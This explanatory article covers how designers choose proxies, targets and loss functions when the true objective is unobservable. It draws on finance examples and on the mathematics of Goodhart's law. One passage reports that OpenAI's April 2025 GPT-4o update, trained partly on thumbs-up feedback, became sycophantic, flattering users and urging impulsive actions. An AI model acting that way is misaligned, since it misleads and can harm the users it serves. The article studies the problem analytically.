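# Choosing and validating objective functions when the true objective cannot be observed directly

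## True objectives, proxies and what a model is fitted to

An objective function gives every candidate model a score, and fitting a model means searching for the candidate with the best score. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes this as the standard way to design a machine learning algorithm, with the designer first writing down the function and the algorithm then searching for the permitted solution that maximizes it. This approach is very general. In a simple regression, the function might be the negative of the average squared error. For a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, it might be the total reward the agent can expect to collect.

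Fitting a model requires a function that a computer can evaluate repeatedly on existing data. The true objective, which is what the designers want from the model, often can't be evaluated this way. For example, an investor wants enough money to live on in old age, and a company wants its chatbot to help people. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives several reasons why such a goal may be unusable: it may take too long to compute, nobody may be able to specify it for a machine, or it may be unknown. Designers then optimise something measurable instead, called a proxy. In the paper's example, nobody has a formula for being a good scientist, so institutions look at the impact of a scientist's work, and because impact is also hard to measure, they count citations.

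One proxy often stands in for another. In Erik Bernhardsson's essay *Optimizing things* (2014), an engineer fits a film recommender to minimise squared error on star ratings. The company cares more about whether users come back, which matters to it because of shareholder value. But fitting a model requires knowing how the objective changes with each of the model's parameters, and nobody can work that out for shareholder value, which depends on many outside events. In the example, a new model has lower squared error than the old one, but user metrics drop when it goes live.

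### Four choices

Four decisions lie between what somebody wants and a fitted model. People often run them together under the single word "objective".

| Choice | Investor | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the designers want (true objective) | Wealth to live on in retirement | Answers that help people |
| The measurable quantity that stands for it | Next-month returns | Ratings of the answers |
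| The rule that scores it (loss or reward function) | Squared forecast error | A reward computed from ratings |
| The parameters that score best | Coefficients of the forecasting model | Weights of the neural network |

Suppose an investor is 45 and wants a certain income from the age of 65. The economist Robert Merton used a similar saver in *The Crisis in Retirement Planning* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) to argue that pension plans track the wrong quantity. They report the value of the account and measure risk by how much that value swings. Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, look very safe by that measure. But they are nearly as risky as the stock market when measured by the retirement income they would buy, according to a Money magazine article on Merton's proposal. The price of a guaranteed income moves with long-term interest rates, while the value of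 the bills mostly doesn't. The choice of a measurable quantity can therefore determine which asset counts as safe before any model is fitted.

Now suppose the investor's model predicts next-month returns. The recorded variable that a model learns to predict is its target, or label. A loss function turns the prediction errors into one number, which training makes as small as possible. For numerical targets the most common loss, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is squared error. Up to a constant factor, for a prediction $\hat y$ and an actual value $y$, it is

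$$\ell(\hat y, y) = (\hat y - y)^2.$$

If the model forecasts a return of 1%, the loss is 4 whether the return turns out to be 3% or −1%. An investor who bought because of that forecast would make money in the first case and lose money in the second.

Designers can change the loss without changing the target. *Components of Machine Learning* (2019) treats the loss function as a design choice, like the inputs, the labels and the class of models. It justifies squared error on the statistical ground that it is the best choice when outcomes follow a bell curve around the prediction, and on the computational ground that it is smooth and convex, which makes the minimum easy to find. Neither reason concerns the purpose of the prediction, such as planning for retirement. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) keeps returns as the target but proposes a different loss, designed so that a model that always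 predicts zero cannot outrank an informative one. It also cites work that replaces statistical losses with economic objectives.

*Decision-informed Neural Networks with Large Language Model Integration for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) states the assumption behind the usual practice, that accurate forecasts of expected returns are enough for good investment decisions. Kelly and Xiu (2023) disagree in *Financial Machine Learning*, arguing that an investor who estimates returns in isolation and then picks a portfolio as if the estimates were exact does worse than one who allows for the noise in them.

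The last of the four choices is the parameters, the numbers inside the model that fitting adjusts. In a linear forecast, they are one weight per predictor plus a constant. The parameters are usually the only choice that people leave to the computer.

For the chatbot, developers make some of these choices twice. They first need a reward function, a rule that scores an agent's behaviour, and training then maximises that score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a common way to get one. People choose between pairs of alternatives, and developers fit a neural network that predicts those choices, then infer a reward function from the network. This network has its own target (the recorded choice), loss and parameters. The developers then fit the chatbot to the reward. Marklund and colleagues write $r^*$ for the reward that expresses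 what the designer prefers and $\hat r$ for the proxy reward. The agent in their model follows the policy, or rule for acting, that maximises the expected value of $\hat r$. Commercial developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the final behaviour. Developers therefore have to choose these weights as part of the reward function.

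Designers rarely make the four choices in order. Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) follows a data science team at a company, called CarCorp in the study, that wanted to improve the quality of the "leads" (potential car buyers) it passed to dealers. The team's task was at one point to match leads with dealers likely to finance them, and at another to sort leads into those with credit scores above and below 500. Because nobody had a settled definition of a lead's quality, Passi and Barocas think it is too simple to call these tasks two translations of one goal.

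In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found similar improvisation. The interviewees put targets together from whatever data they had. They wanted targets that were valid, but also simple, predictable and portable, and that needed few resources. They replaced targets that fell short, for instance because a model could not predict them well. This matters for validation because swapping a hard target for an easier one improves the model's score, and may well make the target a worse stand-in for the goal.

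### Late, latent and contested objectives

A true objective can be out of reach for quite different reasons, and the reason affects which checks on the proxy are possible.

Sometimes the outcome arrives too late. The 45-year-old won't find out until she is 65 how much income her savings buy. Designers in this position can check whether the early measure predicted the outcome in past cases where it is now known. But investors learn and markets evolve, as Kelly and Xiu note, so a pattern that held for people who retired last year may not hold for people who retire in twenty years. There is also a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and Bernhardsson sometimes prefers a more biased metric because it gives results sooner.

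Other objectives are latent, meaning that the quantity has a definite value, at least within a statistical model, but nobody ever records it. The standard example in finance is volatility, the size of the swings that a price is prone to on a given day. People can observe only the return that occurred. Suppose the day's return is $r = \sigma z$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility and $z$ is a random draw with mean zero and variance one. Then $r^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ on average, so the squared return is an unbiased but very noisy measurement of the squared volatility. If $z$ is normally distributed, the standard deviation of $r^2$ is about 1.4 times $\sigma^2$.

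When an objective is latent, the measurement error needs to be checked. More measurements, such as additional prices within the day, will average the error away if it is pure noise, but not if it has a pattern. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) discusses patterned error for courts that want to know who will reoffend but only have records of who was rearrested. Where police patrol more heavily, they will rearrest more people for the same conduct, so a model can predict rearrest well but be inaccurate about reoffending.

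Some concepts are contested, meaning that people disagree about what the quantity is. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe care programmes that give extra help to the patients with the greatest medical need. The tools that select patients often predict future healthcare costs, because billing records exist and costs plausibly rise with need. But "need" could mean how badly a patient will do without help, or how much help would improve the patient's outcome. Liu and colleagues show that these two readings lead to different selection rules, and choosing between them is partly a question of values. Helpfulness is also contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls positive human feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, partly because the helpfulness of some actions is a matter of opinion.

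Neither waiting nor collecting more ratings settles a dispute like that. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) borrows an approach from the social sciences, which have long dealt with abstractions such as socioeconomic status. The approach is to write down the assumptions that link the concept to the data, then examine the proxy's construct validity, which is how well it captures the concept it is meant to measure.

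Most real objectives mix these types, so it is probably better to ask which parts are late, latent or contested than to classify the whole objective as one type. The investor's objective is mainly late, but people can disagree about how much is "enough to live on". A chatbot's medical advice may prove right or wrong within a month, but whether its tone was helpful is never settled in that way.

### Training, held-out data and overfitting

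Training a model means searching for the parameters with the lowest loss (or the highest reward) on a set of examples, the training data. Low loss on those examples is easy to achieve. Twenty years of monthly returns on a stock index make 240 numbers, and a linear model with 240 linearly independent predictors can reproduce all of them exactly, even if the predictors are random numbers. This example is fairly realistic. Kelly and Xiu report that standard macro-finance data sets hold a few hundred monthly observations, and that researchers have proposed hundreds of variables as predictors of individual stock returns.

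Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that the model cannot repeat its performance on other data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that modern neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, so a perfect fit does not prove overfitting. The designer can check for it with held-out (or out-of-sample) validation, which means setting some data aside, fitting the model on the rest and scoring it on the data set aside. With returns, the held-out months normally come after the training months, as they would for a real investor. If the designer also uses the held-out score to pick the best of many models, that score overstates the chosen model's performance, and an unbiased test needs another unused set.

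Some notation makes it easier to see what this procedure measures. Statisticians call the expected loss on new data "risk", which has nothing to do with the riskiness of an investment. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $X$ for the inputs and $f_\theta(X)$ for the model's output. Following Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, let $Y$ be the recorded target and $Y^*$ the unrecorded outcome that people care about. Then the proxy risk $R$ and the true risk $R^*$ are

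$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big], \qquad R^*(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell^*(f_\theta(X), Y^*)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss used in training and $\ell^*$ is what the model's output really costs the people it serves. For an agent, the risks are the expected rewards $\hat r$ and $r^*$ with a minus sign. Terminology can mislead here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe expected accuracy on new data as the "true" objective of supervised learning, with the training score as its proxy. But that accuracy refers to the recorded target $Y$, so it belongs with $R$.

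Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that training finds, $\theta_P$ for those that minimise the proxy risk and $\theta^*$ for those that minimise the true risk. The regret, meaning how much of the true objective the designers lose by using the fitted model instead of the best one, splits into two parts:

$$R^*(\hat\theta) - R^*(\theta^*) = \big[R^*(\hat\theta) - R^*(\theta_P)\big] + \big[R^*(\theta_P) - R^*(\theta^*)\big].$$

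The first bracket comes from imperfect fitting, and it approaches zero as more data and a good search bring $\hat\theta$ closer to $\theta_P$. It can be negative, in which case an imperfectly fitted model serves people better than a perfectly fitted one. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. The second bracket comes from the choice of target and loss, so more data does not reduce it.

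A held-out score averages $\ell$ over recorded values of $Y$, so it estimates $R(\hat\theta)$ rather than the true risk.

OpenAI ran into a version of this gap in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Before launch, the model's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and people had seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The A/B test metrics also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so part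 of the check on the new model used the same quantity that had gone into its reward.

A good score on new data is evidence about the parameters, the last of the four choices. It may not show whether the loss or reward function, or the measurable quantity behind it, serves what the designers wanted.

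## How the target and the loss function shape the fitted model

The best single forecast depends on the loss function, even when a model has learned the probabilities exactly. Suppose a share will return −10%, +1% or +2% next month, each with probability one third. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, −2.3%. Under absolute error, which counts the size of a miss without squaring it, the best forecast is the median, +1%. An investor who buys shares with positive forecasts and sells the others would therefore sell this share under squared error and buy it under absolute error.

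| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2.3% (mean) | 29.6 | 5.1 |
| +1% (median) | 40.7 | 4.0 |

The two forecasts differ because one is the mean of the share's return and the other is the median. The mean is what the investor would earn on average by buying the share repeatedly, and the median is a return that the share is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. More data would not remove the difference, because neither forecast contains a fitting error.

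### What each loss function elicits

A little calculus gives the general result. For a forecast $x$ and a random outcome $Y$, the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]$ has the derivative $2(x-\mathbb{E}[Y])$, which is zero when $x$ is the mean. With absolute error, raising $x$ slightly adds to the error for every outcome below $x$ and reduces it for every outcome above. The derivative is therefore $P(Y<x)-P(Y>x)$, and it is zero when half of the probability lies on each side. (In the share example the outcomes come in lumps, so the derivative jumps from negative to positive at +1% instead of passing through zero.)

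Quantile loss charges different prices for forecasts that are too high and too low. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\ell_\alpha(x,y) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\} - \alpha\big)(x-y),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise. A forecast that is one point too high costs $1-\alpha$, and a forecast that is one point too low costs $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, overshooting costs nine times as much as undershooting, and the best forecast is the 10% quantile, the value that the outcome falls below one time in ten. For the share above, that is −10%. With $\alpha = 0.9$ it is +2%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error, so the median comes back.

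Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a loss function consistent for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected loss. Squared error is only one of many losses that are consistent for the mean. Under mild conditions, they are exactly the functions of the form

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x)$$

with $\phi$ convex, and $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. A forecaster who knows the true distribution should report the mean under any of them. But they penalise errors differently, so a model that is too simple to get every mean right can end up with different parameters under each.

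Some features have no consistent loss. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance, is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. Gneiting shows that no loss function makes it the unique best forecast, so a designer can't train a model to forecast this number alone by choosing a suitable loss.

Problems also arise when people request "a forecast" and choose the error measure afterwards. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset. Each value was the square of a random draw, similar to the squared returns used as a proxy for volatility. One forecaster, the "statistician", knows the data-generating process and reports the true mean each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. In the table, percentage error is the difference between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome, and relative error is the same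 difference divided by the forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician, who forecasts the mean, has the best score only under squared error. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and because the asset's distribution is very skewed, its median is 0.455 times its mean, so forecasting the mean is too high for that loss. When Gneiting let a well-informed forecaster see each loss function in advance and adapt to it, this forecaster had the best score under all of them, tied with the statistician under squared error. The adapted forecast for percentage error was practically zero, because some outcomes are tiny and dividing by them makes the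 percentage error of any ordinary forecast enormous.

This is an extreme case, but percentage error was the most widely used measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, with 44% to 52% of respondents using it. Gneiting advises either telling forecasters the loss function beforehand or asking for a named feature and scoring it with a loss that is consistent for that feature. The issue matters less when outcomes are roughly symmetric, because the mean and the median then nearly coincide.

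### Option prices and the weighting of errors

So far, the forecaster has known the whole distribution. Real models are simplifications that can't fit every observation, so the loss function also determines which observations they fit well. Option pricing is an example. A call option on the S&P 500 is the right to buy the index at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. The Black-Scholes formula computes the option's value from several observable quantities and the volatility of the index. Traders often use the formula in reverse to find the implied volatility, which is the volatility that would produce the market price. A pricing error can therefore be measured in dollars, in percent of the option's price, or in points of implied volatility.

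An error of $1 adds 1 to the loss under squared dollar error, whether the option costs $50 or $5. Under squared percentage error, it adds $(1/50)^2 = 0.0004$ for the $50 option and $(1/5)^2 = 0.04$ for the $5 option, a hundred times as much. Switching from dollar to percentage errors therefore shifts the priority from accuracy on expensive options to accuracy on cheap ones.

Christoffersen and Jacobs (2003), in *The Importance of the Loss Function in Option Valuation*, measured how much this matters using S&P 500 call options on 755 trading days from June 1988 to May 1991. Average prices ranged from $1.53 for short-dated options with strikes well above the index to $62.41 for long-dated options with strikes well below it. Their simple model, "Practitioner Black-Scholes", fits implied volatility as a six-coefficient quadratic function of the strike and the time to expiry, then puts the fitted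 volatility into the Black-Scholes formula. They re-estimated the coefficients every day under each of the three losses, then scored each version under all three, on the same day's prices and on later ones. The table gives the average errors one day ahead.

| Loss used for fitting | Implied volatility error (points) | Dollar error | Percentage error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implied volatility | 2.7 | $0.87 | 12.1% |
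| Dollar | 3.1 | $0.49 | 7.6% |
| Percentage | 3.6 | $0.68 | 6.0% |

In each column, the version fitted with the same loss used for scoring has the lowest error. Standard practice at the time was to fit this model on implied volatility, which needs only a linear regression, and then judge it on dollar or percentage errors. Matching the losses instead cut the next-day dollar error by 44% and the next-day percentage error by half. On the prices used for fitting, the percentage error fell by more than two thirds.

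The Black-Scholes formula is nonlinear in volatility, so volatility errors that average zero produce biased prices. But this bias explains little of the gap. The coefficients fitted on implied volatility varied much more from day to day than the others, and when Christoffersen and Jacobs split the dollar errors into components, most of the difference was random variation. To check whether market movements between the two days were responsible, they also left out one option at a time and priced it from the other options on the same day. The gap was even larger, with an average dollar error of $1.05 for the implied-volatility fit and $0.37 for the dollar fit.

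A mismatch can also change which theory appears to be right. Steven Heston's 1993 model, a standard in the field, lets volatility vary randomly over time. When Christoffersen and Jacobs fitted it on dollar errors, it missed next-day prices by $0.57 on average. The simple model missed by $0.84 when fitted the usual way, so Heston's looks clearly better. But the simple model missed by only $0.49 when it was also fitted on dollar errors. Christoffersen and Jacobs name two earlier studies that fitted the new model with a matched loss and the simple benchmark with a mismatched one. They don't conclude that the simple model is the better theory, because it is a curve-fitting device that doesn't explain how the index moves.

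They also call matching only a rule of thumb, because no general theorem guarantees that it works on new data, where a wrong model with precisely estimated parameters can beat a correct one with imprecise estimates. In one exception from their own results, the version fitted on dollar errors had a slightly lower implied-volatility error twenty days ahead (3.9 points) than the version fitted on implied volatility (4.1).

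### Which stocks dominate the fit

Models that predict stock returns have a similar weighting problem. Researchers usually weight every stock equally in training, and small companies are numerous and volatile. If forecasts typically miss by 20 percentage points for a small stock and 7 for a large one, the squared errors are 400 and 49, so the small stock counts for about eight times as much. But for an investor who holds companies in proportion to their market value, forecasts for large companies matter more because most of the money is in them.

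Howard (2023), in *The Battle of the Models*, found that models trained on the raw returns of all US stocks together overfit to the small ones. Howard instead trained separate models for large, medium and small companies, each on less data than a model trained on all stocks, and merged their forecasts. The test portfolio bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest, weighting each by market value. Its Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that excess return) rose from 1.25 to 1.52. The correlation between forecasts and actual returns across stocks rose from 6.1% to 7.4%.

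Changing the target worked about as well. Howard subtracted the median return of a stock's size group from the stock's own return, so that a single model learned to predict which stocks would beat others of similar size. Subtracting a median doesn't reduce the spread of small stocks' returns, so part of the original problem probably came from movements that whole size groups share, not only from the large squared errors of individual small stocks. Howard's published version, *Choices Matter When Training Machine Learning Models for Return Prediction* (2024), again found similar gains from the two remedies, with the largest benefits for strategies that weight stocks by market value.

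### Returns or ranks

A more drastic change is to discard the sizes of returns and train on ranks. Each month, the best stock gets a 1, the worst gets a 0 and the others are spaced evenly in between. The usual argument is that an investor choosing among stocks needs a stable ordering more than accurate magnitudes. *RankGLU* (2026) makes this argument for a related family of training objectives.

That argument is incomplete because the share with the highest expected rank may not have the highest expected return. Compare the share from the start of this section with another that returns exactly 0% every month. The first share beats the second in two months out of three, so its average rank is 2/3 and the other's is 1/3. A model trained with squared error on ranks therefore prefers the first share, and an investor who followed it would gain in most months but lose money on average, since the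 share's mean return is −2.3%. Training with squared error on returns instead would put the 0% share first.

Models that predict stock returns have often worked better in practice when trained on ranks instead of raw returns. Quantpedia's *Getting the Target Right in Return Prediction* summarises a 2026 study by Nusret Cakici and Adam Zaremba of more than 80,000 stocks in 35 markets from 1994 to 2024. They tested a range of transformations of both the inputs and the target, and the target's transformation mattered far more. Portfolios based on models trained on ranks earned about 1.6% to 1.9% a month, compared with 0.9% to 1.1% for models trained on raw returns. Ranks limit the influence of extreme returns, which are often mostly noise and which squared error magnifies.

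Only part of this gain comes from ranking. Subtracting each month's average return, with or without then dividing by the month's spread, also improved results substantially while preserving the relative sizes of returns. Both methods remove market-wide movement, which doesn't help in choosing between stocks.

Ranks did worse where returns were widely dispersed or skewed, as with very small companies and in many emerging markets. A tiny company with a small chance of tripling in value may have a high expected return, but its rank can't exceed 1 however much it gains. Cakici and Zaremba found that no transformation was best everywhere. Choosing the target by its recent performance added a modest 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month, because the best choice kept changing.

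The target doesn't always make this much difference. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) forecasts a stock's return by finding similar price charts from the past and averaging the returns that followed them. When the system used 1,000 past charts, its Sharpe ratio was between 5.8 and 6.6 whether it was trained on ranks of raw returns or on returns adjusted for industry, company characteristics or common risk factors. This may be because the target affected only which charts counted as similar. Every version averaged raw returns to make its forecast.

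Designers can also keep returns as the target and put the ordering into the loss function. One way is to compare stocks in pairs. If stock $i$ beat stock $j$, a margin loss charges

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\hat y_i - \hat y_j)\big),$$

which is zero once the model's forecast for the winner is ahead by at least $m$. Kwiatkowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Evaluating Loss Functions for Stock Ranking*, trained the same kind of neural network with eight losses on 110 large US stocks, using daily data from 2015 to 2024. Six of the losses mixed squared error with a pairwise term, and one, ListNet, scored the whole list at once. The researchers then simulated buying the five top-ranked stocks each day.

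Squared error alone produced the lowest return, 14.8% a year, compared with 16.2% for the margin loss and 16.0% for ListNet. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was almost the same for all eight loss functions, between 0.073 and 0.077, and the one with the highest correlation returned only 15.0%. Kwiatkowski and Chudziak infer that the loss function affects how well a model with a given ranking ability picks profitable stocks at the top of the list. That is plausible, since five stocks out of 110 barely affect an overall correlation.

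But the evidence for it is weak. Two of the eight losses, hinge and margin, have the same formula in the paper apart from the order of the terms, yet they earned 15.3% and 16.2%. So tuning or chance can apparently produce a gap of 0.9 percentage points, which is more than half the margin loss's lead over squared error.

### How much the choice matters

*Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns* (Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, 2024) compares the effect of such choices with the effect of luck. The researchers listed seven decisions on which published studies differ, including the algorithm, the target variable and whether to transform it, and trained a model for each of the 1,056 combinations. They used each model to forecast US stock returns, then simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against the tenth with the lowest. Average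 returns ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month, and Sharpe ratios from 0.08 to 1.82. These figures ignore transaction costs, as Robeco's *Better by design* points out.

A standard error measures how much a result might vary between samples. Chen and colleagues also computed a "non-standard error", which measures how much the result varies between reasonable research designs on the same data. It was 1.59 times the standard error. The choices of target variable and its transformation were among the five most influential design decisions. The choice of training sample had little effect. This seems to conflict with Howard's results, but Chen and colleagues had already excluded the smallest companies, which may well account for most of the effect of changing the training sample.

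Their recommended target depends on the investor's goal. For an investor who wants high returns relative to other stocks, they suggest training on a stock's return minus the market's return, rather than its return minus the risk-free rate. For an investor who wants high returns after allowing for exposure to the market, they suggest subtracting the market's return multiplied by the stock's beta, a measure of how strongly the stock moves with the market. If a stock with a beta of 0.5 gains 4% while the market gains 6%, the first target is −2 percentage points and the second is +1 (ignoring interest).

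As with Heston's model, the choice of target can affect the answer to a scientific question. Many studies report that flexible machine learning models predict returns better than linear ones. Chen and colleagues found a significant advantage only under certain designs, such as when the target was returns relative to the market.

### When a mismatched target does better

These results mostly support choosing a target and loss that resemble the intended use. Some researchers take this idea to its conclusion and train directly on profit or the Sharpe ratio. However, in *The Label Horizon Paradox*, Song, Liu and Chen (2026) found a case where deliberately moving the training target away from the intended use improves performance on that use.

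A model can predict stock returns over one period better when it is trained on returns over a shorter one. Song and colleagues trained identical neural networks on returns from one day's close to each minute of the next day, using the stocks in a Chinese index of mid-sized companies. They scored all the networks on the return to the next day's close. Networks trained on returns up to a point early in the day did best, and performance declined as the training horizon approached the full day. For predicting returns over the next 30 minutes, training on the same 30-minute horizon was best. For 90 minutes, an intermediate horizon was best.

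Their explanation is a race between information and noise. Let $\alpha(\delta)$ be the share of the predictable information that has reached prices after $\delta$ minutes. In a linear version of the problem, the squared correlation between the forecast and the final return is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha(\delta)^2}{\alpha(\delta)^2 + K(\delta + \delta_0)},$$

where $K$ and $\delta_0$ are constants and the term $K(\delta+\delta_0)$ reflects noise in the training labels, which builds up steadily with time. A longer horizon helps while information is still reaching prices quickly. Once it has all arrived, $\alpha$ stops growing and each further minute adds only noise. Overnight news is mostly in prices soon after the market opens, so an early label contains nearly all of the signal and much less of the noise.

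For this overnight case, Song and colleagues derive an approximation in which a model's correlation with the final return is roughly the correlation between its forecasts and its training label, multiplied by the correlation between that label and the final return. Suppose a network trained on full-day returns reaches a correlation of 0.085 with them, while another trained on early returns reaches 0.15 with those. If early and full-day returns have a correlation of 0.7, the second network's correlation with full-day returns is about 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which is higher than the first network's even though its label is an imperfect proxy.

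Trying every minute as the horizon takes a lot of computation, so Song and colleagues built a procedure that learns how much weight to give each horizon, judging the weights by the loss on the full-day return. It then retrains the model on the best horizon. The correlation with full-day returns improved for all ten network designs in all three Chinese indices they tested, but the financial gain was sometimes much smaller. For one standard network on the mid-sized companies, the correlation rose from 0.085 to 0.103, but the average daily return of the top tenth of stocks rose only from 0.382% to 0.383%.

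Either a matched or a mismatched target and loss can be the better choice, because regret has two parts, one from imperfect fitting and one from the choice of target and loss. A mismatched target usually increases the second part, but it can reduce total regret if cleaner labels reduce the first part by more. Daily stock returns are mostly noise, so cleaner labels can help a lot. Option prices are much less noisy, and Christoffersen and Jacobs had about 50 of them a day to fit six coefficients. Their mismatched loss also produced less stable coefficients than the matched one, so it increased the second part of regret without reducing the first.

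The same reasoning suggests how mismatching can go wrong. Song and colleagues normally start by training the network on an average of all horizons. When they skipped this step, their procedure put most of the weight on the earliest minutes, where returns are easiest to predict, and lost the information in longer horizons. Some data scientists in education and healthcare did something similar by hand when they replaced a target that their models couldn't predict well. Song and colleagues could detect the problem because they had recorded the full-day return and scored every candidate label against it. A designer who trains on a substitute target needs to keep the original one for evaluation.

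## What harder optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlates with the goal on the ordinary cases they measured, such as past stock returns or typical chatbot answers. Optimisation then selects the cases with the highest proxy scores. These are almost always rare, and the correlation among them may be much weaker or even negative. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control.

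*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail, including the regressional and extremal forms. In the regressional form, the proxy contains noise, so selecting high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. In the extremal form, high scores lie in a region where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it does at ordinary scores. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its highest readings understate the likely damage.

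The causal form occurs when the designer's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the true objective, as when a teacher changes students' grades without the students learning anything more. In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure with goals of their own. The usual story is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

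### Selection with normally distributed errors

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $G$ be an answer's true quality, $M$ its score and $\xi$ the error, so that

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Suppose also that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance one. Then $M$ has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and its correlation with $G$ is 0.71.

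The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer therefore has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Its expected quality follows from a standard formula, which for variables with mean zero is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m.$$

With equal variances, half of any score is quality and half is error on average, so the winner's expected quality is 1.77. Selecting on $G$ directly would have given an expected quality of 2.51.

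| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if chosen by $G$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As the number of answers to choose from grows, the gap between the chosen answer's score and its quality widens, but its quality keeps rising. Quality rises even though the proxy becomes less informative. Among the top 1% of answers by score, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.30. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if goal and error are independent and normal, this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

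Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They assume that goal and error are jointly normal with mean zero, and that the goal has the larger variance. Write $a$ for the variance of the goal, $b$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance. For a high threshold $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m,$$

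so the goal still rises without limit. They call this case benign. The variance condition guarantees that $a+c$ is positive, although $a+c$ can also be positive without it, as in the example above. If $a+c$ is negative, the goal falls as the proxy rises, but then the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and anyone who had checked would have rejected it.

### Selection with heavy-tailed errors

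Normal distributions have thin tails, so very large values are extremely rare. They are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, which changes the effect of selection.

Suppose that $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and the designer keeps only candidates with a score above $m$. A perfect candidate ($G=1$) passes if its error is above $m-1$, while a worthless one ($G=0$) passes if its error is above $m$. The ratio of their probabilities of passing measures how strongly selection favours quality. The table gives this ratio for three error distributions: a standard normal, an exponential with mean one, and a power law in which the probability of an error above $x$ is $x^{-2.5}$ for $x \geq 1$.

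| Error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 7.0 | about 15,000 | about $10^{43}$ |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold increasingly favours good candidates. With exponential errors, raising it further eventually makes no difference. With power-law errors, a strict enough threshold hardly distinguishes perfect candidates from worthless ones, because almost every candidate who passes has an enormous error.

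El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several such cases, and all but the last assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the goal is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the error is exponential, then once selection is strict enough, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ is exactly zero and the expected goal stops rising. If the error averages 0.1, the expected goal levels off at about 0.9. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

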